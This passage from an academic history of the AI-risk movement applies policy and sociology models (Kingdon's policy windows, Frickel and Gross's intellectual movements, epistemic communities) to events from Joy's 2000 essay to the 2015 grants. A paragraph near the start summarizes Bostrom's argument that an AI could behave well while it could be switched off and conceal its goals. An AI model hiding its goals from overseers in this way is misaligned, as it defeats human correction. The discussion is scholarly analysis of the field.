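A clean record would not tell them much either. Suppose that someone thinks the yearly risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.1 percent. The chance of getting through fifty years safely is about 61 percent at the higher risk and 95 percent at the lower. After fifty safe years, their confidence in the higher figure should therefore fall from 50 percent only to 0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.95), or about 39 percent. (Bostrom added that only survivors can examine the record, which may make it weaker evidence still.)

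The argument applies to the final disaster but not to every smaller one. Birkland's definition includes events that suggest greater harm to come, and an AI system could injure many people without threatening the species. An advocate could prepare for such an accident if AI improved slowly enough for one to happen before the final disaster.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave a reason to distrust accident rates, the most natural indicator of danger from AI. He imagined that early AI systems would cause accidents because they were not clever enough, and that accidents would become rarer as the systems improved. Engineers would conclude that more intelligence meant more safety. But a system that understood its situation could behave well for as long as people were able to switch it off, so officials who watched the accident rate would see it fall while the danger grew. Nobody could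 have tested this argument in 2014, and it depends on the system having goals of its own that it is able to conceal.

Some evidence suggests that governments wait for disasters before they act. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports interviews with sixteen people who worked on policy for AI or biotechnology, including officials of the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Several thought that better controls would come only after something terrible had happened. In late 2019, one adviser recalled that the United States had rethought its view of threats only after September 11, and feared that the world would treat pandemics the same way. Another interviewee, who wrote AI policy, did not know what the response to a big international AI crisis would be. The sample was small and recruited partly through the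 researchers' own contacts, so it is weak evidence about policymakers in general.

### Bill Joy's essay

In April 2000 *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, which made many of the computers that ran the early internet. Joy expected that by 2030 people would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He feared that intelligent robots, engineered organisms and self-copying nanotechnology could each get out of control.

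Joy's article received wide press coverage that spring because of his reputation, not because the technology had suddenly changed. On 1 April Douglas Hofstadter held a public debate at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity, with Joy and Kurzweil among the speakers. This attention came three months before the Singularity Institute was founded, and was probably more than the institute received in its first five years.

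Joy himself joined the problem to a proposal, relinquishment, but Yudkowsky thought relinquishment would do harm. He therefore could not use the attention to promote Friendly AI without first arguing against Joy, who had attracted it. Relinquishment also suited a research field badly, since nobody could agree to it on everyone's behalf. No one in AI made a decision on the proposal. Joy began a book on the subject but never published it.

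The concern had more effect on nanotechnology, where advocates could attach it to an existing government programme. President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. In April 2003, Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, testified at a House hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology. Congress gave the programme a legal basis that December, in an act that required it to consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop AI that "exceeds human capacity".

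Superhuman AI therefore got into a federal law less than four years after Joy's article, though we cannot tell how much the article contributed. This is close to what Kingdon meant by spillover, since the subject came in through a window opened for another issue. But the clause does not appear to have changed what any AI researcher worked on, and the advocates most wanted to get the subject onto the scientific agenda.

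### The AAAI panel

AI researchers themselves created the next opening. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading professional society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The panel's roughly two dozen researchers met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA experiments in 1975.

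AI had changed little by then, and the success of neural networks on ImageNet was three years away. But the society had a president who took the subject seriously, which is a fair counterpart to turnover among officials. People outside the field were also talking about superhuman AI more than before, partly because of the Singularity Summits. One of the panel's three groups had the job of examining such concerns.

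Horvitz and his colleagues joined the problem to a different proposal from the institute's. Nobody from the institute was on the panel. According to the interim report of August 2009, the members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale, but they thought more research on understanding and checking the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. The group on public concerns also suggested explaining to people outside the field why radical outcomes were unlikely.

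The panel had no money to award and decided nothing beyond the contents of its report. If a window counts as successful only when it changes what researchers work on, this one failed. It may still have helped with softening up, because two dozen respected people had spent a weekend on the question without damaging their careers and had named a research topic that did not require belief in the Singularity. In December 2014 Stanford announced the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a series of similar reviews that Horvitz and his wife had endowed. The following month Horvitz, Selman and another panel member, Thomas Dietterich, who was by then president of AAAI, signed the open letter on AI safety.

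### The conference and the grants of 2015

Several things changed in 2014, though none of them was an AI accident. Companies were paying high salaries for neural network experts, and Google's purchase of DeepMind made general AI look like a serious business. In May the physicist Stephen Hawking warned about superhuman AI in a newspaper article written with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in July. In August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

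Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had just founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with Jaan Tallinn and three others. From 2 to 5 January 2015 FLI held a private conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Its guests included academic AI researchers, the founders of DeepMind, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Tegmark also worked with Russell and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, on a document setting out research priorities.

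"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" turned a general worry about AI into topics that a computer scientist would recognize. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, and validity means ensuring that a system that meets its specification doesn't still do something unwanted. Security concerns protection against deliberate attack, and control concerns how people can correct a system after it starts to go wrong. The paper also discussed long-term dangers, but a researcher could begin work on any of the four topics with the software of 2015.

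FLI published the document with an open letter that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. Leading researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, and eventually more than 8,000 people did. Signing was easy because it required no one to give up anything. On 15 January, FLI announced a $10 million gift from Musk. It invited applications that month, with first proposals due at the start of March.

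Nearly 300 teams applied, and on 1 July FLI announced awards to 37 of them, totalling about $7 million. About $1.2 million of this came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization that Holden Karnofsky helped to run. Three years earlier, he had advised people not to give to the Singularity Institute. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a centre on AI policy that Bostrom was to lead. The Singularity Institute, by then called MIRI, received $250,000, which was above the average of just under $190,000 but less than 4 percent of the total.

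The sums were small compared with the roughly $1.1 billion that the US government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015 alone. The number of applications may also overstate how many researchers were worried about AI, since researchers are always looking for money and could make work on verification or security qualify by changing its emphasis. Some of the 300 teams had probably become worried about AI, while others were applying because there was a new funder. This matters less for the scientific agenda than it may seem, because a professor who takes a grant mainly for the money may still train a student on the subject.

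The attention may have had more important results than Musk's gift to FLI. In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI with $1 billion in pledges, a hundred times the size of the gift. The laboratory promised to develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit. Concern about AI had helped create another organization trying to build it, much as Yudkowsky had intended to do in 2000. In August 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Because the centre could supervise doctoral students, its effect on the field was likely to last longer than that of a single round of grants.

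### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley put "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" online. They defined accidents as unintended, harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and used a cleaning robot to illustrate five general problems in machine learning. The robot might knock over a vase because its instructions mention only dirt. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. It might need human advice too often for people to keep up, damage itself or something else while trying new methods, or behave badly in a building unlike the one it learned in.

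For each problem, the paper suggested experiments, many of which a student could run in a simple simulated world. Friendly AI had lacked doable problems of this kind. Researchers could also work on these problems without believing that machines would ever surpass humans. Amodei and his colleagues said that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios.

A single paper does not put a subject on a field's agenda, and this one was a preprint that surveyed problems without solving them. It is still better evidence than the open letter, because active researchers wrote it and were choosing what to spend their own time on. Several of them worked in laboratories that other researchers wanted to join.

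"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out much of what the founders had wanted. Its five problems do not include Yudkowsky's central one, keeping an AI's goal stable as it improved itself. Amodei and his colleagues placed MIRI and Bostrom's institute in a "futurist community" that had raised concerns about superintelligence, and remarked that MIRI's work was more philosophical and had paid little attention to modern machine learning. Kingdon expected ideas to change as specialists combined them with other ideas. Here, the specialists kept the general worry about machines that do not do what people want, but replaced most of the original proposal.

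### Windows seen in hindsight

Hindsight makes it easy to call 2015 a policy window, but an observer might have said the same of Joy's article in 2000 or Horvitz's panel in 2009. Petridou and colleagues accept that nobody can know in advance whether an event will become a focusing event. A fair test of timing also has to count the openings that produced no policy change, and researchers rarely study failures. In their review of 71 articles on policy entrepreneurs and crises, Petridou and colleagues single out one, about a British political scandal of the 1980s, as a rare account of an entrepreneur who failed.

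Kingdon's partial answer was that many windows open on a schedule. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, sorted windows into four types. Routine windows open with fixed procedures such as budgets and elections. Discretionary windows depend on a particular politician's choice. Spillover windows open for an issue related to one already under discussion, and random windows follow a crisis or accident. He expected the most regular types to be the most common.

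Howlett tested this by counting how often members of the Canadian parliament mentioned acid rain, nuclear power, capital punishment, drugs, the constitution and Native affairs between 1977 and 1992. He used spectral analysis, which breaks a series of numbers into regular cycles. All six subjects had clear cycles, which would not appear if attention were random. Mentions of acid rain, for example, rose and fell yearly and half-yearly. Mentions of every subject also rose after the speeches in which the government announces its programme. Discretionary windows were less common. Newspaper coverage of capital punishment ran about two months ahead of mentions in parliament, with a correlation of 0.34, but he found no similarly strong lead for the other subjects. He found no random windows.

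The result supports Kingdon less than it first appears to. Many of the correlations were weak, between 0.12 and 0.22 for the government's speeches. Parliament sits on a calendar, so some of the cycles may only reflect when members were there to speak. A test for cycles is also likely to miss a single burst of attention after a disaster. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened in those years, and it would be surprising if neither had mattered to the Canadian debate on nuclear power. Still, Howlett showed that researchers can identify some windows without first knowing their outcomes.

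Research fields have many routine windows, such as conference deadlines announced months ahead, regular funding rounds, and the change of AAAI president every two years. These recurred throughout the period, so they cannot explain why the subject advanced in 2015 and not in 2005. The advocates could have submitted papers to a major AI conference in any year from 2000, but for a long time they rarely tried. If anything, this suggests that they lacked work that referees would accept, rather than openings.

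FLI's call for proposals passes a stricter test and was a window in the full sense. It had a deadline, applicants had a much better chance before it than after, and anyone could have identified the window in January 2015, before the awards. But Kingdon's entrepreneurs wait for elections, budgets and disasters to open windows, and FLI opened this one itself. Tegmark and his colleagues had already brought the problem, the research topics and the donor together when they announced the deadline, so the coupling came before the window, which reverses Kingdon's usual order.

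FLI could do this because in science anyone with money can create an occasion for a decision. The conference organizers could similarly choose their date, but they did not control the mood at the time. A call for proposals on the same topics in 2005 would probably have attracted far fewer teams, and perhaps no respected researchers to judge them. Musk would also have had less reason to pay for it.

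### Whether a slow problem needs a window

Some problems reach an agenda without a decisive moment. Petridou and colleagues distinguish fast-burning crises, such as the September 11 attacks, from creeping ones, which develop over a long time and have no clear beginning or end. American doctors prescribed opioids freely for three decades, while many people treated addiction as a weakness of character, before opioid addiction was recognized as a crisis. Tobacco also caused harm slowly, which gave people time to change their minds about what the public good required.

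Concern about AI risk grew gradually between 2000 and 2016, as it had with opioids and tobacco. It built up through books, meetings and private conversations, and no single date separates the years when researchers ignored the subject from the years when they did not. But opioids and tobacco were killing people throughout, and people could count the deaths, whereas superhuman AI had killed nobody. The only clear increase was in AI's capabilities, which most researchers regarded as progress.

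Slow problems also lead to arguments about what the problem is. Petridou and colleagues cite Dana Dolan's study of extreme weather and climate policy, which found that such arguments tend to end in familiar remedies. Similarly, once respected AI researchers took up AI risk, they turned to verification, security and better statistics, which computer scientists already knew how to do. That made the subject easier for them to accept, and may also have led them to underestimate how different the original problem was.

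A policy window explains well when 37 teams received money and why so many people applied within a few weeks, but it does little to explain why researchers had become willing to discuss AI risk at all. That willingness seems to have come more from the rapid improvement in AI after 2012 and from years of argument that had made the subject familiar. Some research would probably have followed without FLI's grants, though later or on a smaller scale.

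### Who did the coupling

A problem broker, as Knaggård uses the term, argues only that something needs to be done. She developed the idea from research on climate policy, where some scientists insisted that climate change was a public problem but deliberately avoided recommending policies. She expects this to be common when a problem is new or depends heavily on scientific knowledge, and both were true of AI risk. One person can be both a problem broker and a policy entrepreneur.

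Knaggård's broker uses knowledge, values and emotion to persuade people of what the problem is, who is responsible for it and why they should care. Bostrom was good at the values and could explain why extinction would be worse than other disasters, but around 2002 he had little technical knowledge to offer about how AI would cause it. Yudkowsky had a more detailed account of the danger, but few researchers accepted it as knowledge. Knaggård rejects an older term from sociology, "claims-maker", because her brokers aim at policymakers, while a claims-maker defines a social problem without necessarily asking government to act. The older term describes the founders of 2000 more accurately.

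A broker's success also depends on position, and Knaggård, in *Framing the Problem*, identifies time, access and credibility as crucial. Yudkowsky had plenty of time but very little access or credibility. By 2014 Bostrom had all three among philosophers and donors, and some credibility among computer scientists. Russell, Horvitz and Dietterich had far more credibility in AI, which they had earned through their work on other problems.

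In January 2015, it was mainly Tegmark, Russell, Tallinn and Musk who joined the problem to a proposal and a source of money. None of them had been an organized advocate in 2000. Bostrom took part more directly than Yudkowsky, through his book and his colleague Dewey. Several of the later figures fit what Zohlnhöfer and Herweg call a political entrepreneur, someone in a leading position who may not have helped develop an idea but works to get it adopted after a policy entrepreneur has convinced them. Tallinn became concerned after reading Yudkowsky and meeting him in 2009. Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's book.

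The founders also influenced the field indirectly. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met Peter Thiel through the institute's Singularity Summit in 2010, and his fund became one of the company's first investors. DeepMind's success then made AI risk seem less remote. Paul Christiano, then a young mathematician, attended the institute's first research workshop in November 2012. He won a $50,000 award from FLI in 2015 and co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" a year later.

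Not all of the concern came from the founders. In 1995, when Yudkowsky was still a teenager, Russell and Norvig asked in the first edition of their textbook what would happen if AI succeeded. Horvitz had his own reasons for setting up the panel. AI improved so fast after 2012 that some prominent researchers would probably have raised the alarm without the founders. But they would have had fewer arguments ready, and without Tallinn and Bostrom it is doubtful that anyone would have had a conference, a research agenda and a donor in place by January 2015.

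## Other models of how new concerns enter science

A policy window helps explain the grants of 2015, but not why AI researchers had slowly become willing to discuss the danger. Sociologists have models of intellectual change that don't depend on a government or a policy window. Scott Frickel and Neil Gross's model, which compares new schools of research to social movements, fits the AI risk advocates best.

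### Scientific movements

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) sets out the conditions under which such movements are likely to emerge, gain prestige and become a stable part of academic life. It draws on failed movements as well as successful ones. This gives it an advantage over the lists of policy entrepreneurs' qualities, which are based largely on people who succeeded.

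Frickel and Gross define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme or similar project "in the face of resistance from others" in the field (quoted in Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*). Members knowingly organize to promote the programme. It has to conflict with what the field expects, since people who meet no resistance can simply publish their work. Frickel and Gross call these movements inherently political, because a new programme moves posts, money and attention to different people. They also expect every movement to end at some point.

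Frickel's earlier book, *Chemical Consequences*, is about a movement that began with a warning, as AI risk did. In the late 1960s some geneticists feared that common chemicals were causing mutations that people would pass on to their children. Alexander Hollaender, who had long directed the biology division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the founding of the Environmental Mutagen Society in 1969. In 1973 the biochemist Bruce Ames published a cheap test that used bacteria unable to make a nutrient they need. If a chemical causes mutations, some of the bacteria regain the ability and grow into colonies, which a technician can count two days later. The geneticists' concern led to an established field, genetic toxicology.

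Yudkowsky hardly fits Frickel and Gross's definition in January 2000, when he wanted to build an AI and thought academic researchers weren't worth the trouble. He fits from 2001, when the institute began promoting Friendly AI to other projects. Most AI researchers ignored the institute instead of resisting it, but the definition requires only that a movement's practices go against the field's expectations. The advocates' practices did, because they wrote at length about minds that nobody could build, without a program or a proof. Frickel and Gross's definition fits the advocates better than Kingdon's does because it doesn't require anyone in government to be listening.

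### Complaints from respected people

Frickel and Gross propose that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people in a field object to its main tendencies. *R5* (2023), a reader's published notes on their article, explains that breaking with a field endangers a career, and that older, established scholars can take this risk most safely, followed by well-connected younger scholars.

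For AI, this predicts at most a weak movement until leading researchers became dissatisfied with the field's neglect of danger. Some leading researchers were dissatisfied in the early 2000s, but because they thought AI lacked ambition. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, said in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s", and Nils Nilsson, a former president of AAAI, urged his colleagues in 2005 to aim for human-level intelligence again. These complaints matched the aims of a related movement for "artificial general intelligence", which Ben Goertzel helped to lead and which held its first full conference in 2008.

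Concern about AI risk acquired an organization without any such support from inside the field. The reasoning behind the proposition suggests this was possible because Yudkowsky had no career in AI to lose. The proposition fits AI researchers better. Little happened among them until people such as Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell took an interest, and Russell objected to something central to the field, which had spent decades making machines better at optimizing whatever objective they received. In November 2014 he pointed out in an online discussion on Edge that a machine optimizing many variables will often push the ones its objective leaves out to extreme values, and that the result may be very undesirable if people care about one of those variables.

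Frickel and Gross's definition more naturally dates the movement from 2001, when it began in a different place and among people of lower status than their theory predicts. A defender of the theory could instead date the movement from around 2014, when high-status people were voicing complaints, as the theory predicts, but that would be choosing the date to fit the theory.

### Resources

Movements are also more likely to succeed when conditions outside their control give them access to jobs, prestige, organizations and, above all, money and chances to publish. *R5* adds that a movement's members eventually need secure academic posts. People in less prestigious posts matter too, since they often organize conferences and do editorial work.

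This model correctly predicts that the advocates would make little progress in their first years. It also fits the uneven progress that followed. Bostrom's Oxford institute brought academic jobs and a respected name in 2005. After 2006 Peter Thiel and other donors could pay for staff, but they could not get the work accepted by a leading AI conference. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Rees had been president of the Royal Society, so people could no longer dismiss the whole subject as a hobby for people on an internet mailing list. Even so, by the end of 2014 hardly any university had hired a computer scientist mainly to work on AI risk.

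The proposition may be circular, because Frickel and Gross count institutional stability as part of success, and that stability consists largely of jobs and money. Someone who finds that AI safety had both resources and success in 2015 may have measured the same thing twice. The order of events somewhat reduces this problem, because the positions at Oxford came ten years before the large round of grants and helped Bostrom and his colleagues do the work that attracted later donors.

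The AI case differs from Frickel and Gross's model in one detail. According to *R5*, they expect a shortage of jobs to breed dissent. In AI, concern spread after 2012, when companies were competing for researchers and anyone dissatisfied could easily find another job.

### Places to recruit

A movement also needs places where its members can spend time with possible recruits. Frickel and Gross call these micromobilization contexts, a term from research on social movements. Their examples include laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments. Graduate programmes are especially useful because students are still choosing what to work on.

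For the first nine years the advocates had mailing lists, a few conferences and, from 2005, a small institute in Oxford. LessWrong followed in 2009, and its readers soon began meeting in person in many cities. Hardly any of this activity took place in computer science departments. The theory therefore predicts that the movement would recruit philosophers, programmers and mathematically inclined readers of the site, but very few doctoral students in machine learning.

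Recruitment more or less followed this prediction. Paul Christiano was a mathematician. Nate Soares, a software engineer at Google, attended a workshop in December 2013, joined the institute's staff the following spring and became its director in 2015. Kingdon's model makes no comparable prediction about who will join, because his entrepreneurs need allies for a particular decision, not people who will spend their careers on the subject.

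A website was an unusual place to build a scientific movement, and a sociologist who studied only university departments would have missed the movement. The advocates could recruit through the website without anyone in AI granting them access, but the disadvantage was that recruits learned the subject from one another. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided some of academia's faults by building their own intellectual world, but may have given up some of academia's strengths. Cheng and colleagues found that ideas spread less when the people using them had mostly worked together before.

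### Framing

The remaining proposition is that a movement's success depends on presenting its ideas to match the concerns of people in the field. *R5* breaks this down into how intellectuals see themselves, how the movement describes its shared identity, how it tells its own history, and how it sets itself apart from competitors.

By these standards, Friendly AI was badly suited to AI researchers. Many of them saw themselves as builders of things that worked, and Yudkowsky told them that their best methods were unsuitable and that success might kill everyone. The movement's shared identity came from transhumanism, its early history was a story about the Singularity, and it set itself apart from nearly all of academic AI. The theory predicts that researchers would reject the idea, and that it would spread once somebody restated it in their terms.

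The institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in January 2013. In December 2014 it published a technical agenda for aligning superintelligence with human interests, largely a set of open problems in logic, probability and decision theory. Russell went further by describing the danger as a machine pursuing an objective that people had specified badly, a problem any engineer has seen on a small scale. The research priorities of January 2015 also used familiar topics, and respected researchers signed the accompanying letter.

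The proposition fits this case well, although the alarming version of the idea remained useful. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking reached far more people in 2014 by talking about superhuman machines than Russell could have by talking about badly specified objectives, and Musk then paid for the research. The movement seems to have needed the alarming version for donors and the press, and a duller version for computer scientists. Frickel and Gross concentrate on people inside intellectual fields, so their theory applies mainly to the duller version.

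### MIRI questions Frickel

The advocates knew of this theory. MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, interviewed the theory's co-author in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, published on 28 July 2014. Muehlhauser summarized the definition and the four propositions, which he described as promising but not the result of a comprehensive analysis. He then asked what follow-up work existed, what practical use the research might have and which studies Frickel most wanted to see.

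Frickel thought the theory's most obvious users would be academic experts who wanted to change the direction of research in their field. In his view, ideas win when their supporters build networks and alliances strong enough to overturn an orthodoxy or defeat challengers, and it is largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science. But he was cautious about treating the theory as a recipe for organizing experts, saying it was "still under development" for that use.

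He also noted that case studies describe one movement in detail but show relatively little about the wider conditions that produce movements, so he wanted comparisons between disciplines and countries. He hoped to find out whether intellectual movements come in waves, as protests do. New interdisciplinary social sciences such as criminology appeared in the 1930s, and universities began degrees in women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s, but he didn't yet have a systematic way to identify movements over long periods.

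If there are such waves, AI risk advocates may have benefited from one. Protest researchers have suggested that an early movement can help later ones, for example by building networks they can use. Effective altruism, a movement to find and fund the most useful ways of doing good, took shape between about 2009 and 2012 and supplied AI risk advocates with donors and recruits. The help went both ways, since many early effective altruists read LessWrong.

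Frickel also expected movements in science to provoke organized opposition, of the kind climate scientists had faced. Between 2000 and 2014 the AI risk advocates had many individual critics but almost no organized opponents. Perhaps they were not yet successful enough to be worth organizing against.

The interview is good evidence that the institute was interested in how scientific movements succeed, but it is no evidence that the institute followed the theory. MIRI was interviewing outside experts on many subjects at the time, including computer security, and the name change and first workshops came before the interview. Muehlhauser did continue to study how movements succeed. In 2017, by then at the Open Philanthropy Project, he published case studies of how new fields had grown, including bioethics and the conservative legal movement in the United States.

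The date matters for testing the theory, because if advocates chose their tactics after reading Frickel and Gross, a match is weak evidence for it. As far as anyone can tell, most of the period from 2000 to 2014 is free of this problem, but later years may not be.

*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* also objects that the theory is not the general theory its title suggests, but a set of generalizations about conditions that help or hinder movements, with little on how particular institutions and networks bring about change. The objection is fair for AI risk. The theory correctly identifies recruiting places as important, but explaining why a discussion site worked better than a newsletter requires studying LessWrong itself.

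### Epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas popularized the concept of epistemic communities in 1992 to explain how experts influence governments. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes his definition of an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a subject and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" about it. Members of the community share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy project.

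The standard examples show that being "recognized" is a demanding requirement. In the 1960s, American scientists and strategists argued that defences against nuclear missiles would only lead the other side to build more missiles. Officials listened because these people had worked on the weapons, and their argument contributed to the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limiting such defences.

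The AI risk advocates of 2000 shared some beliefs, including that superhuman AI was possible and that its goals would matter enormously. But they had no common policy project, since Yudkowsky opposed regulation, and no agreed way to settle disputes about a machine that did not exist. Most importantly, recognized AI experts did not regard Yudkowsky as one of them, and Bostrom's expertise was in philosophy. The founders were therefore not an epistemic community, since the concept requires recognized authority, whether or not the group turns out to be right.

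Belfield applied the term to a different group. His "AI community" included researchers, engineers, graduate students, campaigners and some other technology workers, and he examined its activism from 2013 to 2019. His examples included an open letter about autonomous weapons, which about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed, as well as the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. He judged the community by five conditions from the political scientist Mai'a Cross, under which experts are more persuasive:

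- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
- The experts have access to the people who decide.
- Respected data exist, and the experts' aims are compatible with existing institutions' norms.
- The experts act early, or while the decision is still a technical one.
- They are more credible and united than their competitors.

Belfield concluded that the AI community largely met all five standards. By the same standards, the advocates of around 2002 were early, and their issue was uncertain and not prominent. They had almost no access, no data on the danger and little credibility. They were fairly united, though Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about a lot.

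The comparison suggests that AI risk gained expert authority when recognized experts adopted it, and that the founders gained little themselves. Still, Belfield's community may be too broad for Haas's definition. A campaigner against autonomous weapons and an engineer worried about superintelligence need not share a policy project or beliefs about causes. Belfield mentions doubts about the community's unity on military AI. He was also describing some of his own colleagues, since he worked at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had helped to found.

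Belfield's other explanation, which does not depend on expert consensus, is that AI researchers were scarce and expensive to replace, so they could bargain with their employers. In April 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's work for the Pentagon, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Similar bargaining may have helped the AI risk advocates earlier. According to press reports, DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of selling their company to Google in January 2014. Yudkowsky could not have bargained like this in 2000, because he did not work for an AI company or have one that another company wanted to buy.

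Kingdon's model often leaves it unclear who does the work in each stream. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, address this by assigning a type of group to each one. They place epistemic communities in the problem stream. In the policy stream they place instrument constituencies, which are groups attached to a favourite policy tool, such as supporters of carbon emissions trading. They place advocacy coalitions, whose members share political beliefs and compete to get their preferred policies adopted, in the politics stream.

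Around 2000, AI risk had no epistemic community to define the problem with authority and no coalition trying to win a political decision about it. Yudkowsky most resembled a member of an instrument constituency, since he offered a superhuman AI as the remedy for poverty, death and the dangers of nanotechnology, much as supporters of emissions trading might recommend it for several kinds of pollution. But instrument constituencies promote tools of government, which his proposed AI was not. Mukherjee and Howlett accept that people may belong to more than one group, and treat the amount of overlap as a question for research. In this case nearly everyone overlapped, with the same few dozen people defining the problem, proposing the remedy and asking for money, so there were not really separate groups for an entrepreneur to connect.

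Mukherjee and Howlett also quote a claim by Haas and Emanuel Adler that the effects of an epistemic community are hard to reverse, because its definition of a problem guides everything that follows. The founders' definition did not last. By 2016 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had replaced much of it with one based on accidents in machine learning, which is another sign that the founders lacked the authority Haas had in mind.

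### The later AI safety community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) analysed four activities of the community that eventually grew from these beginnings: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They found that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", whose recruiting and research strengthened each other. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, take a job at a technology company and then use safety research from the same forums that had influenced their choice of career.

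Ahmed and colleagues use "epistemic community" more loosely than Haas. They mean a community with clear shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and they leave out Haas's requirement that others recognize its expertise. They can therefore apply the term to people whose authority many other researchers reject. The founders of 2000 come close to meeting this looser definition, since they shared values and argued in a recognizable style, but they do not meet Haas's.

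In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said the team began by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The people they noticed had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Much of the research appeared on web forums without peer review, and the researchers built on one another's work very quickly. Ahmed is openly critical of the community and said the institutions that took up its ideas had fallen for hype.

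The study started from one donor, which probably made the community look more united than the whole field was, because donors tend to support people who share their views. It also describes a community that had been growing for two decades, so it can't show how the founders got it started. It is more useful for checking Frickel and Gross's theory, because career advice, forums and prizes are all ways of meeting and keeping recruits, and the community had evidently put great effort into them.

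A little independent evidence supports the worry about weak checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. With only ten papers in the sample, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as about 28 percent. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly. Navaie coded all the papers himself and had no comparison group, so the result does not show that alignment research is checked less well than other AI research.

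### Founders and challengers

Two further models come from the study of organizations. In 1988 the sociologist Paul DiMaggio described the first, institutional entrepreneurs, as organized actors with enough resources to create new institutions that serve interests they value highly. They try to change the rules and habits that people in a field take for granted, and they succeed when people take a new practice for granted too.

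This idea covers the founding of new institutes, which Kingdon's model leaves out. Later work on it also identified a difficulty that fits this case. Outsiders who have reason to change a field's habits lack the resources, which are held by people at the centre who have little reason to want change. Yudkowsky had the outsider's problem, but Bostrom could work on a marginal subject from a post at Oxford. By 2014 they had created institutions, but thinking about catastrophic risk was not yet an ordinary part of AI research.

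*Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (Fligstein and McAdam, 2010) describes society as many overlapping arenas in which groups compete for advantage under rules they mostly understand. Incumbents benefit from the rules, and challengers want different ones. Challengers who are good at getting others to cooperate, which the paper calls social skill, may get the rules changed, but they usually need a disturbance from outside or from a neighbouring arena.

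The most successful challengers within AI in these years were the neural network researchers, whom much of the field had neglected before 2012. Their success brought in large companies and made powerful AI easier to imagine. It also made people less sure what AI might soon do, which gave outsiders from neighbouring fields such as philosophy a better hearing. This account explains the change of mood around 2014 at least as well as Kingdon's model does.

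The model explains less well what the winners did next. It implies that new incumbents will defend the arrangement that favours them, but several prominent neural network researchers signed the open letter of 2015. Signing required no sacrifice from them, however. It is also strange that the advocates benefited from this disturbance, because Yudkowsky had argued that neural networks were the wrong way to build a safe AI.

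### Where Kingdon does better

None of these models deals with timing as directly as Kingdon's. Frickel and Gross list conditions that favour a movement, but these can't explain a sudden rush like the grant applications of early 2015. Fligstein and McAdam's idea of disturbances comes closest, but a disturbance can unsettle a field for years, which is too imprecise for an advocate deciding when to publish a proposal.

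Kingdon's model also better explains cases where a solution exists before anyone has agreed on the problem. *R5* reports that in Frickel and Gross's model, researchers must first become dissatisfied and then work out an alternative. Yudkowsky's early grievance was that academic AI was too weak to build the machine he already wanted. Anyone who starts from the movement's later complaint, that AI researchers neglected safety, will misread what he was doing in 2000.

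| Model | Who acts | On whom or what | What counts as success | What it explains about 2000–2014 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
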